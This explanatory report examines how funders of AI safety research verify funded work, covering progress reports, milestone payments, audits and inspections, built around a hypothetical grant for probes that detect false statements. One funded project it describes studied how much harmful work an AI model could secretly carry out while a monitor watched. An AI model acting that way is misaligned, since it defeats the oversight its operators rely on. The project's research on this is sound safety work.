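# How sponsors verify that funded AI safety work was done: attestation, peer review and reputation compared

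## What a sponsor has to verify

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on making a model do what people intend, on testing models for dangerous abilities, and on reading what goes on inside them. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for much of this work through grants. The sponsor, meaning whoever puts up the money, usually pays in advance. The grantee, the person or organisation that receives it, goes off and does the research, and some months later the sponsor gets a report and perhaps a paper. Verification means finding out whether the work in that report took place. (When an AI company pledges to do safety work of its own, the public is in much the same position as a sponsor.)

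Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, puts its grants for technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, across more than 200 grants. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, awarded more than that 2025 total in a single grant of $160 million to the alignment research organisation Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Governments also fund this work. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, announced its first 60 awards in February 2026, totalling £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

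Funders have too few staff to follow all this money or visit many laboratories. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesses, lists 70 AI safety staff and 226 grants in 2025 for Coefficient. It lists one full-time employee and 234 grants for Manifund, an online funding platform, though independent "regrantors" make many of Manifund's funding decisions.

### Paying for work one cannot watch

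Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the sponsor) gets an agent (the grantee) to do something on its behalf. The two want somewhat different things, and the agent knows more about what is going on. A homeowner who pays a roofer has the same problem, but can see whether the roof leaks when it rains. *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* treats all of science policy this way, as non-scientists delegating to scientists.

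*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) divides the grantee's advantage into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what the applicant knows before the award and the sponsor does not, such as how good the idea really is. Sponsors put a lot of work into uncovering it. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board before choosing its 60. All of this happens before the funded research begins. Verification has to deal with hidden action, which is what the grantee does after the award, out of the sponsor's sight.

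Research is a hard case of hidden action. Carnehl and colleagues describe a research grant as an upfront payment without contractually enforceable goals, because neither side can define the outcome in advance. A roofing contract, by contrast, can specify a finished roof. The sponsor may also lack the specialist knowledge needed to judge the research afterwards. If a project produces nothing, the sponsor cannot easily tell whether the researchers were unlucky or idle.

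*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) models that last difficulty mathematically. In the model, a project's risk is the probability that it yields nothing publishable even if the researcher gives full effort. A researcher who makes no effort is certain to produce nothing. Failure is therefore stronger evidence of idleness on a safe project than on a risky one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one grantee in ten does nothing and the other nine give full effort. If each project has a 5% chance of failing despite full effort, about 69% of the grantees who produce nothing publishable were idle. If that chance is 50%, about 18% were.

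The sponsor could respond by rewarding only results. Gross and Bergstrom argue that science already does roughly this, and that it leads researchers to choose safe projects, which leave evidence of effort, over riskier ones that would move the field faster. A sponsor who could confirm effort some other way would have less reason to punish failure, which seems to be the best argument for verification from the grantee's side. The model does not cover very large projects such as those in particle physics, where coordinating a huge team makes everyone's effort visible, but this exception does not apply to a grant to two or three people with a cloud computing account.

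The usual discipline on grantees is the prospect of the next grant. Carnehl and colleagues set out a simple model of it, due to Maurer and Scotchmer (2004). A researcher gets a private benefit *v* from holding a grant, and doing the work costs the researcher κ in effort. In each later period the researcher has a probability λ of coming up with another idea worth funding, and discounts the future at a rate *r*. The sponsor cuts off anyone who idles. Idling therefore saves κ today and forfeits a stream of future grants worth (λ/*r*)(*v* − κ), so the researcher works only if

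λ ≥ *r*κ / (*v* − κ).

With *v* = 10, κ = 6 and *r* = 10%, the threshold is 0.15, and a researcher who expects a fundable idea less often than that does better to take the money and idle. The model assumes that the sponsor learns at the end of each period whether the researcher worked, an assumption Carnehl and colleagues themselves call somewhat stringent. If the sponsor catches idleness only half the time, the same arithmetic doubles the threshold to 0.30, and more researchers do better to idle because the threat of losing future money is weaker.

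Sponsors often rely on another organization to know what happened to their money. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project and depends on the UK institute for that information. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and several philanthropies set up in late 2023, had an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Meridian's knowledge of the earlier grantees had to be passed on to the Forum.

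### An example grant

In an example grant, a sponsor pays $300,000 over twelve months to a small team that will test whether probes can detect false statements in three open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team promises a dataset, the code, 200 logged runs and a paper.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces when the model processes a sentence. The researchers feed the model a large set of statements that they have labelled true or false, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a formula that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the statement is false. They test the formula on statements not used in the fitting. Each run covers one model, one layer and one choice of settings, and produces a log file with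 the settings and the score. If the probe does well on the new statements, the activations contain some information that correlates with truth and falsehood. That information might one day help people notice when a model asserts something that its own activations indicate is false.

The grant is hypothetical, but its size is typical. The Alignment Project's awards in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects under the same scheme get up to $165,000 a year each. Open Philanthropy listed grants in this area from $18,548, for a dashboard of AI models' biological capabilities, to $5.4 million, for a governance programme at Oxford.

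### Six claims inside "the work was done"

When the team reports at the end of the twelve months that it did the work, that can mean at least six different things. A sponsor who confirms one of them may learn nothing about the next.

The simplest thing for a sponsor to verify is *spending*, meaning that the money went to the researchers' salaries and computing time as budgeted. Spending can match the budget even if nobody ran an experiment that year. For example, a university might pay a postdoctoral researcher every month and keep accurate payroll records while the researcher spends the year finishing a paper for somebody else.

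*Activity* is the claim that the promised work took place, in this case that people built the dataset and carried out the 200 runs. Suppose they did, but the probes did badly, and the lead researcher, who needs a good result, types better figures into the paper's main table. The sponsor could have watched every run and still receive a paper with false results.

The failure there is in the *origin of results*, the claim that the paper's figures came from the runs in the log, with nothing altered and no inconvenient runs left out. Tracing every figure back to the log would still not show whose runs they were. A student in another laboratory may have done all 200 two years earlier, with another sponsor's money.

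A sponsor must separately verify *authorship and date*, meaning that the people named did the work during the period the grant paid for. This also matters when a team budgets for two researchers but has an AI agent do most of the work without telling the sponsor. The sponsor might not object, but it would want to know.

A sponsor has to verify *soundness*, meaning that the methods support the conclusions. Work can be unsound even if the right people did it in the right year and reported it honestly. Suppose a team trains a probe to detect false statements, but most of the false statements in its dataset contain the word "not" and most of the true ones don't. The probe scores 97% because it detects negation, and the team mistakenly reports that it detects falsehood.

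Suppose the dataset is repaired and the probe does separate true from false statements about geography in all three models. The remaining claim is *relevance to safety*, meaning that the result bears on the problem that led the sponsor to pay. This sponsor worries that a model might give its users information that its own internal activity marks as false. A probe that detects a false sentence about the capital of Peru, in text the researchers wrote themselves, may have no bearing on that worry. People who work on probes could disagree about whether it does.

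One of the six can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, volunteers might have done all the runs while the money went on something else, in which case activity holds and spending fails. It is more useful to group the six by the kind of evidence that could settle them. Spending, activity, origin, and authorship and date are questions of historical fact. An investigator with access to every bank statement, machine and person involved could answer them without any opinion on whether probes are a good idea. Soundness and relevance have to be judged by someone who understands the subject.

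The six do not cover *value*, meaning whether the work mattered. A relevant and sound result can be worth very little if another group published the same thing a month earlier. A well-run study can be valuable even when it finds that probes do not work. Value also depends on what other people do later. Coefficient Giving's letter describes an example at about the scale of the probe grant. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A sponsor could have confirmed at the time that the five fellows in the first cohort turned up and did research. No check could have established that the programme would grow to several cohorts a year of around 100 people, or that, by its own count, over 80% of its alumni would be working full-time in AI safety and security. A sponsor has good reason to care more about value than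 about any of the six, but it cannot fairly hold a grantee to it after twelve months.

### Attestation, peer review and reputation

Most ways to check these claims fall into three groups, all of which draw on the progress reports grantees write about their own work.

Attestation is a statement by an identifiable party or device that something specific happened, in a form that lets others check who vouched for it. It can be institutional, as when an auditor signs off the accounts or a university confirms that it employed the researcher from January to December. It can also be cryptographic, so that anyone can check mathematically where the statement came from and that nobody has changed it since. Gross and Bergstrom point out that a scientist's effort is fully visible to bosses and colleagues but not to the distant people who hand out the rewards. An institutional attestation passes some of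 that local knowledge on to the sponsor. An attestation covers only what the attester saw or the device recorded. If a team invents a log file and signs it, checking the signature won't reveal that the log is false.

Peer review is the judgement of research by other researchers in the field. It is naturally suited to checking soundness and relevance. A good reviewer of the probe paper would ask about the word "not", and might ask what geography has to do with deception. But the reviewer normally works from the manuscript and assumes that the 200 runs happened, so a favourable review is weak evidence about activity and no evidence about spending.

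A reputation system is an arrangement that records past conduct and lets it affect future funding. It can be an informal phone call between programme officers or a formal public database of finished grants. Unlike attestation and peer review, it need not produce any evidence about the current grant. A good record makes honest work more likely because it helps the sponsor choose whom to fund and gives the grantee something to lose. Carnehl and colleagues argue that the threat of losing future funding is limited, because a researcher can apply to a different funder or may seldom need outside money. A reputation system also depends on attestation and peer review, since somebody has to find out how the last grant went before anyone can record it.

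## Progress reports, milestones and funders' own follow-up

Sponsors usually find out what a grantee did by asking for a report. Someone at the funder may read it and use it to decide whether to make the next payment. AI safety funders vary widely in how often they ask for reports. A team on a British government grant may report every month, while a team with a small private grant might fill in one short form.

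### What the grantee agrees to send

The Alignment Project is one of the stricter funders. DSIT, the UK's science ministry, pays for some of its grants under a standard agreement, though the project's other funders may use their own terms. The agreement includes a blank table for each project's milestones, with a measure and a frequency for each milestone. Every month, the grantee reports on its performance and the ministry reviews the grant. The ministry's grant manager is a research lead at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, so whoever reads the probe team's report would probably understand the work. The grantee may not change the project on its own initiative and must report any delay immediately. After a review, the ministry can leave the grant unchanged, raise or cut it, rewrite the targets, demand a plan for catching up, or end the grant.

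The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious long-term research, requires a report every quarter. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires the grantee to rate its technical work and its delivery red, amber or green, describe progress on the last quarter's milestones and send its costs. On programme grants above £500,000, the team must also write about what it has learned, what is going wrong and who has joined or left. Those parts are optional for smaller grants, which would include the probe grant. Every project ends with a closure report. The agreement also names the key researchers, and the grantee must tell ARIA promptly if one of them can't continue. This duty helps ARIA know who is doing the work, which progress reports otherwise tend not to establish.

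Private funders mostly ask for less. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for projects of up to $500,000 and one year, told applicants to include a clear timeline with well-defined milestones and to confirm in advance that they could sign the grant agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page reserves the fund's remaining money for narrowly scoped projects, for which milestones are easier to write. Grantees of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that makes grants of about $10,000 to over $300,000, send brief, regular updates on spending and progress, according to its *Secure AI Grant*. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, explains that it can give money as a "gift", with a simple letter and lighter reporting than a grant. Schmidt Sciences still funds long projects one year at a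 time, and each new year depends on reported progress.

### Paying by milestone

A funder that pays the full grant upfront has little leverage over the grantee afterwards. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) describes a single lump sum as normal. For larger multi-year projects, the institute may pay in tranches, releasing each one only after the grantee has completed and reported the previous milestones. If a sponsor split the $300,000 probe grant into four tranches of $75,000 and the team vanished after the first, the sponsor would lose $75,000.

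Payment in arrears shifts the risk to the grantee, who does the work first. Before DSIT pays a claim, it has to be satisfied that the grantee has carried out the activities for that period and paid for them. ARIA also pays in arrears, monthly or quarterly. (Retroactive funding, where the sponsor waits until the work is finished and judged, is the extreme case.)

This protects the sponsor, but the grantee needs cash to fund the work until it is paid. Suppose the probe team starts in January and spends $25,000 a month. On the ministry's terms, it could claim for January by the tenth working day of February, then wait up to 30 days after approval. Even with instant approval, the first payment might not arrive until the middle of March, when the team has spent about $62,500. With quarterly claims on ARIA's terms, the first payment could come in early May, after about $105,000 of spending. A university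 can cover that spending while it waits, but three people with a cloud account probably can't.

AISI's Challenge Fund makes grants of up to £200,000. Three months after launching the fund in March 2025, AISI announced monthly payments to ease cash flow for smaller organisations. According to its *Grants* page, AISI now ties each payment to a milestone-based report and asks grantees to attend regular progress meetings. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets the same payment terms for the Alignment Project. Under both schemes, AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

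The choice of milestone matters at least as much as the payment date. If the sponsor pays when the probes reach 90% accuracy, the team has a reason to report 90% even if they don't. A team paid for logging 100 runs gets its money whether or not the probes work. ARIA takes the second approach in its template, where the drafting guidance says that outputs should "only be used to determine whether the relevant task has been performed". That seems right for risky research, where a sponsor wants to pay for effort rather than luck, but it means that 100 badly designed runs also meet the milestone.

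The two British agreements treat unsatisfactory progress differently. If DSIT considers progress unsatisfactory, it can declare a default and give the grantee 30 days to repay everything it has received, though it must first allow a reasonable chance to fix any problem it considers fixable. ARIA can suspend or end a grant for many reasons, but its letter provides for repayment of the entire grant only in cases of bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy. A grantee who might have to return money already spent on salaries has a strong reason to overstate its progress, so DSIT's harsher terms may produce less honest reports, though neither funder has published evidence on this.

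Milestones can also become outdated during a project. ARIA changed the direction of *Safeguarded AI*, its £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, because AI capabilities had advanced faster than it had projected. It cancelled a planned second phase of work on physical applications and turned towards cybersecurity. It let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. A first-phase team could therefore meet every milestone in its agreement even though ARIA's priorities had changed.

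### What US law requires

US tax law requires some sponsors to collect reports. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code covers private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company. A private foundation can generally give to a university or another public charity with no special follow-up. If it gives to a company, or to a foreign organisation that it has not found to be equivalent to a US public charity, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility".

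The foundation first looks into the grantee's record and management. The grantee then signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, repay anything it spends otherwise, keep its books available, and report at least once a year on spending and progress. It sends a final report after spending all the money, and the foundation reports the grant on its own tax return. A foundation that skips these steps owes an initial tax of 20% of the grant, or $60,000 on the probe grant.

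Research grants to individuals fall under a separate rule. The Internal Revenue Service must approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance. The recipient must report at least once a year and submit a final report on what they accomplished and how they spent the money. If a report doesn't arrive, the foundation must investigate and withhold further payments where it can. The expenditure responsibility rules similarly require it to try to get the missing report and stop paying in the meantime.

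A foundation would have to get at least one report from the probe team if they were a start-up or three independent researchers, but it might not have to get any if they worked at a university. In either case, the foundation isn't legally required to check a plausible report unless something gives it reason to doubt. These rules don't apply to public charities that make grants, so the Long-Term Future Fund, which was part of one, could decide for itself how much to follow up.

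### Sempere's review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017, many of them to individuals working on AI safety, until its managers decided to close it (*Closing the LTFF*, 2026). The managers had other jobs. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, reports that they generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund while the number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. They also had 878 applications to handle that year. If each of the 263 grantees had sent a final report that took half an hour to read, reading them all would have taken about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks for one full-time person. That is not much for a fund giving away $9 million a year, but none of the managers had that much time to spare.

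In 2021 an outsider tried to find out what had become of the fund's earlier grants. Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, took the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He ran a brief search for each one on Google and on two online forums where people in the field post their work, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He deliberately kept the effort small, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He set aside five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out:

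| How the grant turned out | Share of the 23 grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 26% (6 grants) | 22% ($178,500) |
| About as expected | 22% (5 grants) | 18% ($147,250) |
| Less well than hoped | 13% (3 grants) | 10% ($80,000) |
| Unsuccessful | 13% (3 grants) | 13% ($110,000) |
| Very little information | 26% (6 grants) | 36% ($287,900) |

The six grants in the last row matter most for verification. They averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest, so the search found too little information on some of the larger grants. The share of the fund's grants that did as well as expected or better could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded.

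Sempere at first took the silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. A sponsor who judged them by a web search would have accused them wrongly. Asking the grantee was often enough to find out what had been done. One grant of $50,000 supported a community hub in Moscow whose website was in Russian. Sempere wrote to the organiser, who replied that the money had kept the hub going until 2020 and that it was now running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he was relying on the grantee's word.

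His ratings are one person's quick judgements, and he calls them fairly speculative. Some of the grants were not for research. But he was understandably surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done the exercise. Barnes writes that the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, also had no process for evaluating grants retroactively, and relied on a short form that it asked grantees to fill in after six months. The form helped with any later application from the same person, and gave managers some sense of what their money had bought.

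The Long-Term Future Fund's later reports look back at particular grants. The report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, which covers May 2023 to March 2024, draws on a progress report from a Stanford master's student with a $40,680 grant. He had produced several publications, been accepted to four PhD programmes and was graduating early, so he would not need all the money. The fund probably would not have learned about the unneeded money from a web search. The managers picked these cases because they were interesting, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from them.

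The fund can receive exactly what it paid for and still be unsure how valuable the work was. In the fund's previous report, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), Zhang discusses a $71,000 grant for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets. The grantee gave the fund a written report. Zhang still thought the grant had been a reasonable bet, but was "a bit confused" about how happy to be with the outcome.

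### A final report that includes a dead end

A grant made through the online platform Manifund shows what a useful final report can look like. Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, asked for $32,000 to spend three months on AI safety research, measuring how much harmful work a model could secretly do while a monitor watched it complete an ordinary software task. He listed his goals as "examples, not commitments". Joel Becker, a funder who had worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, paid the full amount, mainly because his colleagues there were excited about Peters's work.

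The final report is a short comment under the original proposal. Peters writes that this grant and another from Manifund produced a published research note on "time horizons" in offensive cybersecurity. A time horizon, a measure METR developed, is roughly the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Ten security professionals took part in the study. He also reports that earlier work on choosing attacks and testing monitors never became a finished product. That work was an important part of his proposal, and someone who read only the published note would not have known that he had tried it and stopped. The project ran longer than planned, and a further grant covered the shortfall.

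The report's strongest evidence is of activity. Anyone can read the note and see that a study exists, and people would not usually invent an abandoned direction to look good. The evidence of spending is weaker. Peters puts the cost of the cyber work at approximately $70,000, but the items he lists total about $75,000. Loose rounding could easily explain the gap, but a sponsor would need invoices or an outside audit to be sure.

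A sponsor has to rely largely on Peters's word for who did the work and when. He had already completed a piece on AI time horizons in offensive cybersecurity before he applied, so a sponsor would have to compare it with the funded work to see what the money added. A narrative note of this kind is almost no help in establishing where the results came from, because a reader can't trace a figure in it back to a run without the logs. A specialist would have to read the study to judge whether it is sound. Peters can usefully explain why he thinks the work matters for safety, but he isn't a neutral judge of that.

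A self-report has some value even though the grantee writes it. Suppose the probe team does nothing all year. It can stay silent about this until the sponsor asks how many runs it has finished. Then it must either admit the truth or lie in writing, and under both British agreements materially misleading information is grounds for ending the grant. Some people who would neglect the work would not lie about it. The report also gives a later auditor or reviewer specific claims to check, such as that two named people completed 200 runs on three models.

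### Who sees the report, and what it costs

Readers can easily confuse funders' public write-ups with reports from grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) explains at length why the managers chose each grant, and mostly covers what grantees planned to do. The managers showed it to grantees before publishing it. One anonymous entry describes a $41,869 grant to a PhD student, who expected to spend it on things like home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaning service to free up time for research.

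The fund later made public reports optional. EA Funds, which housed the fund, explained that several people had said the reports kept them from applying. Some worried about future jobs, and others might want money for mental health support. Bergal and colleagues count 52 grantees who asked for no public report in the 16 months to April 2023. These grantees received $1.41 million, roughly 12% of the money paid out. Bergal defends the change as giving up some transparency to make more good grants.

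Donors objected to the fund's private grants. They are sponsors too, but one step further from the work, and have to trust the managers to have checked it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor in the same circles, collapsed in November 2022. Commenters on the EA Funds announcement then asked whether the organisation still expected people to give without knowing where the money went. One had suggested describing private grants without naming the recipients. The fund partly did this in its next report, in which Zhang and colleagues anonymised 25 grants and left out only 13 grantees entirely. Zhang had also come to like anonymous grants a little less, suspecting that some people asked for anonymity merely because having a public funding source is annoying, though another manager disagreed.

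Privacy is a good reason to keep reports unpublished, but grantees can still write them. A researcher who would hate to see a failed project discussed on a public forum may be willing to tell one grant manager about it. This distinction matters for the broader complaint that reporting burdens small grantees and deters risky work, because the best evidence for that complaint here, the feedback to EA Funds, concerned publicity. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, describes its funding as "tolerant of failure", and EA Funds promises quarterly public reports on what it funds and why. Neither commitment would stop the new fund from asking each grantee privately what happened.

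A private report may protect a grantee whose risky project fails, because it is evidence of effort. It can only do so if the funder doesn't punish grantees for reporting bad news, which is a reason to prefer ARIA's repayment terms to the ministry's.

Reporting is a real burden when the funder sets the requirements without regard to the size of the grant. A monthly report that takes a day to write uses 12 working days a year, or about 5% of one researcher's time. A one-page quarterly report that takes half a day uses two days a year. For the probe team, that page could give the number of runs finished, the money spent, who did the work (including any AI agents), and what the team had dropped, with a link to the logs. Even this is too much for the smallest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund once gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computer chips for a study of how models follow instructions. He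 published the paper and the benchmark, which the fund could read instead of a report.

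## Financial audits and site inspections

A progress report is the grantee's own account of the year. A sponsor who wants an outside account can have an accountant audit the books or send people to inspect the research. Both produce an institutional attestation. Accountants have long-established rules for producing one. Inspections of the research itself are much less common outside medicine.

### How an accountant would audit the probe grant

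The audit starts from a claim, here a financial statement. Suppose the probe team declares $192,000 in salaries, $84,000 in cloud computing and $24,000 in travel and administration.

The auditor normally tests those figures against the terms of the grant agreement. A typical agreement accepts a cost only if the team paid it within the twelve months, for this project, and kept a record. If the sponsor gave the money as a gift with a one-page letter, the auditor has little to test. The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter to the reader. The European Court of Auditors (ECA), which audits the EU's budget, sets that threshold at 2% of spending, which would be $6,000 on the probe grant.

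Checking everything would cost too much, so the auditor draws a sample, usually all the largest items and a random selection of the rest. If a project pays three people monthly, it makes 36 salary payments a year, and the auditor might check nine. For each one, the auditor asks for the employment contract, the payslip, the bank statement showing the transfer, and the researcher's time record of days spent on the project. The time record is weaker evidence than the bank statement because the researcher fills it in and a manager signs it, whereas the statement comes from the bank. An auditor can confirm that a signed time record lists 18 days for March but cannot see what the researcher did on those days.

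The auditor then puts any discrepancies to the team, hears the explanations and signs an opinion. A "clean" opinion means that the auditor found no material problem. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) explains that an auditor gives a "qualified" opinion for problems that are not pervasive and an "adverse" one for widespread problems. In October 2026, the ECA issued a clean opinion on the reliability of the EU's accounts for 2025, a qualified opinion on the EU's pandemic recovery fund and, for the seventh year running, an adverse opinion on EU spending. The EU had recorded its payments correctly, including many it should not have made. A sponsor who hears that a grantee "got a clean audit" should therefore ask what the opinion covered.

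### Levels of assurance

People use the word "audit" loosely for several different jobs, and the sponsor's choice among them decides how much the signature is worth.

In a full audit, the accountant gives *reasonable assurance*, which means collecting enough evidence to state positively that, in the accountant's opinion, the financial statement is correct in all material respects. The reader can conclude that a large error is unlikely but cannot rule one out, because the accountant saw only a sample and may have missed a careful forgery.

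*Limited assurance* involves less work. The accountant mostly questions staff and compares the figures with the budget and earlier periods, and traces few payments to the bank. The accountant then gives a conclusion in negative form, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is materially wrong. The reader learns only that a professional made a fairly quick check and saw nothing odd.

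With *agreed-upon procedures*, the sponsor, or the grantee on the sponsor's terms, orders a list of specific checks. The accountant carries them out and reports each result without giving an overall opinion. For example, the report might state that all but one of nine payslips matched the bank transfers, and that the exception differed by $400. The reader has to decide whether $400 matters and whether the list covered the right things.

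An agreed-upon procedures engagement looks like the weakest service an accountant offers, but it may suit a sponsor of research best because the agreed list of checks need not be about money. An accountant with no knowledge of AI research can still count 200 log files and compare their dates with the cloud provider's invoices.

### The EU certificate and the US Single Audit

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, relies on agreed-upon procedures. An organisation that requests €430,000 or more over the life of a grant must file a certificate from a qualified auditor with its final report, according to *Certificate on the Financial Statements (CFS) in Horizon Europe*, guidance from FFG, Austria's research funding agency. The threshold applies to each organisation separately, so five partners could each receive €400,000, or €2 million in total, without filing a certificate. The threshold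 rises to €725,000 for an organisation whose accounting systems have a low-risk rating, according to *Systems and process audit procedure*.

CERN's *HEARTS Financial aspects*, slides for partners in a Horizon project, calls the certificate a "factual report" that helps the funder decide whether the declared costs are eligible. The Union of European Federalists' *UEF 2025 Report on certificate on the financial statement* (2025) is a completed example from another EU programme. It covers costs of €315,060.76 for 2024, which is about the size of the probe grant. The accountant confirms that they carried out the agreed procedures on costs and revenues and followed the profession's ethics code, including its rules on independence. The certificate shows that an accountant checked the costs, but it doesn't cover how well the federalists did their work.

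The US Single Audit is an audit in the strict sense, and the auditor issues opinions at the end. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Audit Requirements* (2026) generally requires one from any non-federal organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal awards in a fiscal year. The threshold was $750,000 for fiscal years that began before October 2024 (Federal Audit Clearinghouse, *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*). The auditor examines the organisation's financial statements, its internal controls and its compliance with the conditions of its federal awards.

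The auditor doesn't examine every award. According to OpenGrants' *What is a Single Audit and who needs one?* (2026), the compliance work has to cover 20% of federal spending at a low-risk organisation and 40% elsewhere. US rules also let the auditor treat a university's federal research awards as one large programme. At a university that spends $500 million a year on federal research, a $300,000 project is 0.06% of that programme, and the auditor may never open its file. A clean Single Audit is therefore good evidence that the university has working controls, but weak evidence about any one grant. The compliance test doesn't cover a foundation's grant at all, because the money is not federal.

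Thompson Grants' *Audit Threshold Increases to $1M In Final Revisions to Subpart F* reports that when the US government raised the audit threshold, its budget office commented that an audit "is not a substitute for proper monitoring". The filing deadline supports this, because an organisation can file its Single Audit up to nine months after its fiscal year ends. An auditor may not report on a payment made in January until September of the following year, when the probe project would have been over for nine months.

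If the probe team were an independent group with no other income, it would fall below both thresholds, so a private sponsor would have to order and pay for its own check.

### How much error auditors find in research spending

The ECA takes a random sample of EU payments every year and estimates what share of the money the EU should not have paid under its own rules. For 2024 the estimate was 3.2% in the part of the budget that consists mostly of research, down from 3.3% in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. That is above the 2% line, though below the 3.6% for EU spending as a whole. (The overall figure rose to 3.8% for 2025.)

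Most errors in research grants concern pay. Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish information service on Horizon Europe, reports that the 2024 sample included 99 research projects, of which 26 had measurable errors and 24 had errors in personnel costs. Such errors can include calculating a daily rate from the wrong salary or claiming more days than the time records support. The EU had simplified its cost rules for Horizon Europe, but projects under the new rules did about as badly as those under the old ones.

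A quarter of the projects had errors, but only about 3% of the money was affected, so most of the errors must have been small compared with the grants. Most are also not evidence of dishonesty. The European Court of Auditors' *Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases* explains that the error rate does not measure fraud, inefficiency or waste. The auditors reported 19 cases of suspected fraud that year across the whole EU budget. The error rate doesn't measure the quality of the research either. A miscalculated daily rate raises it even if the study is brilliant, and a worthless study with perfect timesheets adds nothing to it.

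Lump-sum grants can reduce errors of this kind because grantees don't have to report costs or submit timesheets. The funder fixes a price in advance and pays it when the grantee completes the agreed tasks. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) describes research as a high-risk area with frequent errors. The auditors still want safeguards on lump sums, according to Euronews' *Simpler rules for next EU budget could weaken spending oversight* (2026).

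Their caution seems right. With a lump sum, auditors no longer check costs, which accountants are good at, and must instead judge whether anyone did the task. The EU's pandemic recovery fund already pays governments for reaching milestones rather than for their costs, and Apelblat reports that the ECA found payment requests in 2025 with targets that had been changed without explanation. A sponsor who pays by milestone should at least keep the original list and have somebody other than the grantee compare the results with it.

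### Inspecting the research itself

American cancer trials have one of the oldest systems of site inspection. Dozens of hospitals run a trial together, each treating its own patients and sending data to a central office. Staff at the central office see forms rather than patients, so they are in much the same position as a sponsor of AI safety work.

Under the US National Cancer Institute's rules, a hospital in such a group can expect a visit at least once every three years. The visitors are mostly doctors, nurses and data managers from elsewhere in the group. They choose a sample of patients and compare the hospital's charts with the forms the central office received. They check whether each patient signed a consent form, met the entry criteria and got the right doses, and whether the scans support the reported response. They also look at the ethics committee's approvals and the pharmacy's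 drug records.

*A Successful System of Scientific Data Audits for Clinical Trials* (Weiss et al., 1993) reviewed the reports of all the visits in the first 11 years of the programme at one such group, Cancer and Leukemia Group B. Faulty paperwork, especially in ethics approvals and consent forms, was common at first but became less so over time. Misconduct was found in well under 1% of audits. The study did not compare these hospitals with ones that had no visits, so some of the improvement may have come from a general tightening of consent procedures in those years.

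The low rate of misconduct is also hard to interpret. Few doctors may have cheated, or the visits may have missed some who did. Hospitals usually know about visits in advance, and a carefully falsified chart will match the falsified form.

In another cancer group, a surgeon at Saint-Luc Hospital in Montreal falsified records in breast cancer trials for more than a decade, from 1977 to 1990, often to enrol ineligible patients. Staff at the central office exposed him after noticing different dates on two copies of one patient's surgical report. The National Cancer Institute then sent auditors to other hospitals in the group's best-known trial, which had compared removing a breast tumour with removing the whole breast. *The National Cancer Institute Audit of the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project Protocol B-06* (Christian et al., 1995) found that the hospitals' records supported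 the trial's data, and its conclusion stood.

### A visit to the probe team

An inspector might not need to travel to visit a three-person team whose work is in a cloud account. Read-only access to the account and a day of video calls would cover most of what there is to inspect.

The inspector would pick some runs at random from the list of 200. For each one, the inspector would find the matching entry in the cloud provider's usage records, the version of the code that existed on that date, and the saved activations. The inspector could then refit the probe on the saved activations, which often takes minutes, and check whether the score is the same. This makes an AI project easier to inspect than a cancer trial, where nobody can repeat a patient's treatment to check whether the tumour shrinks.

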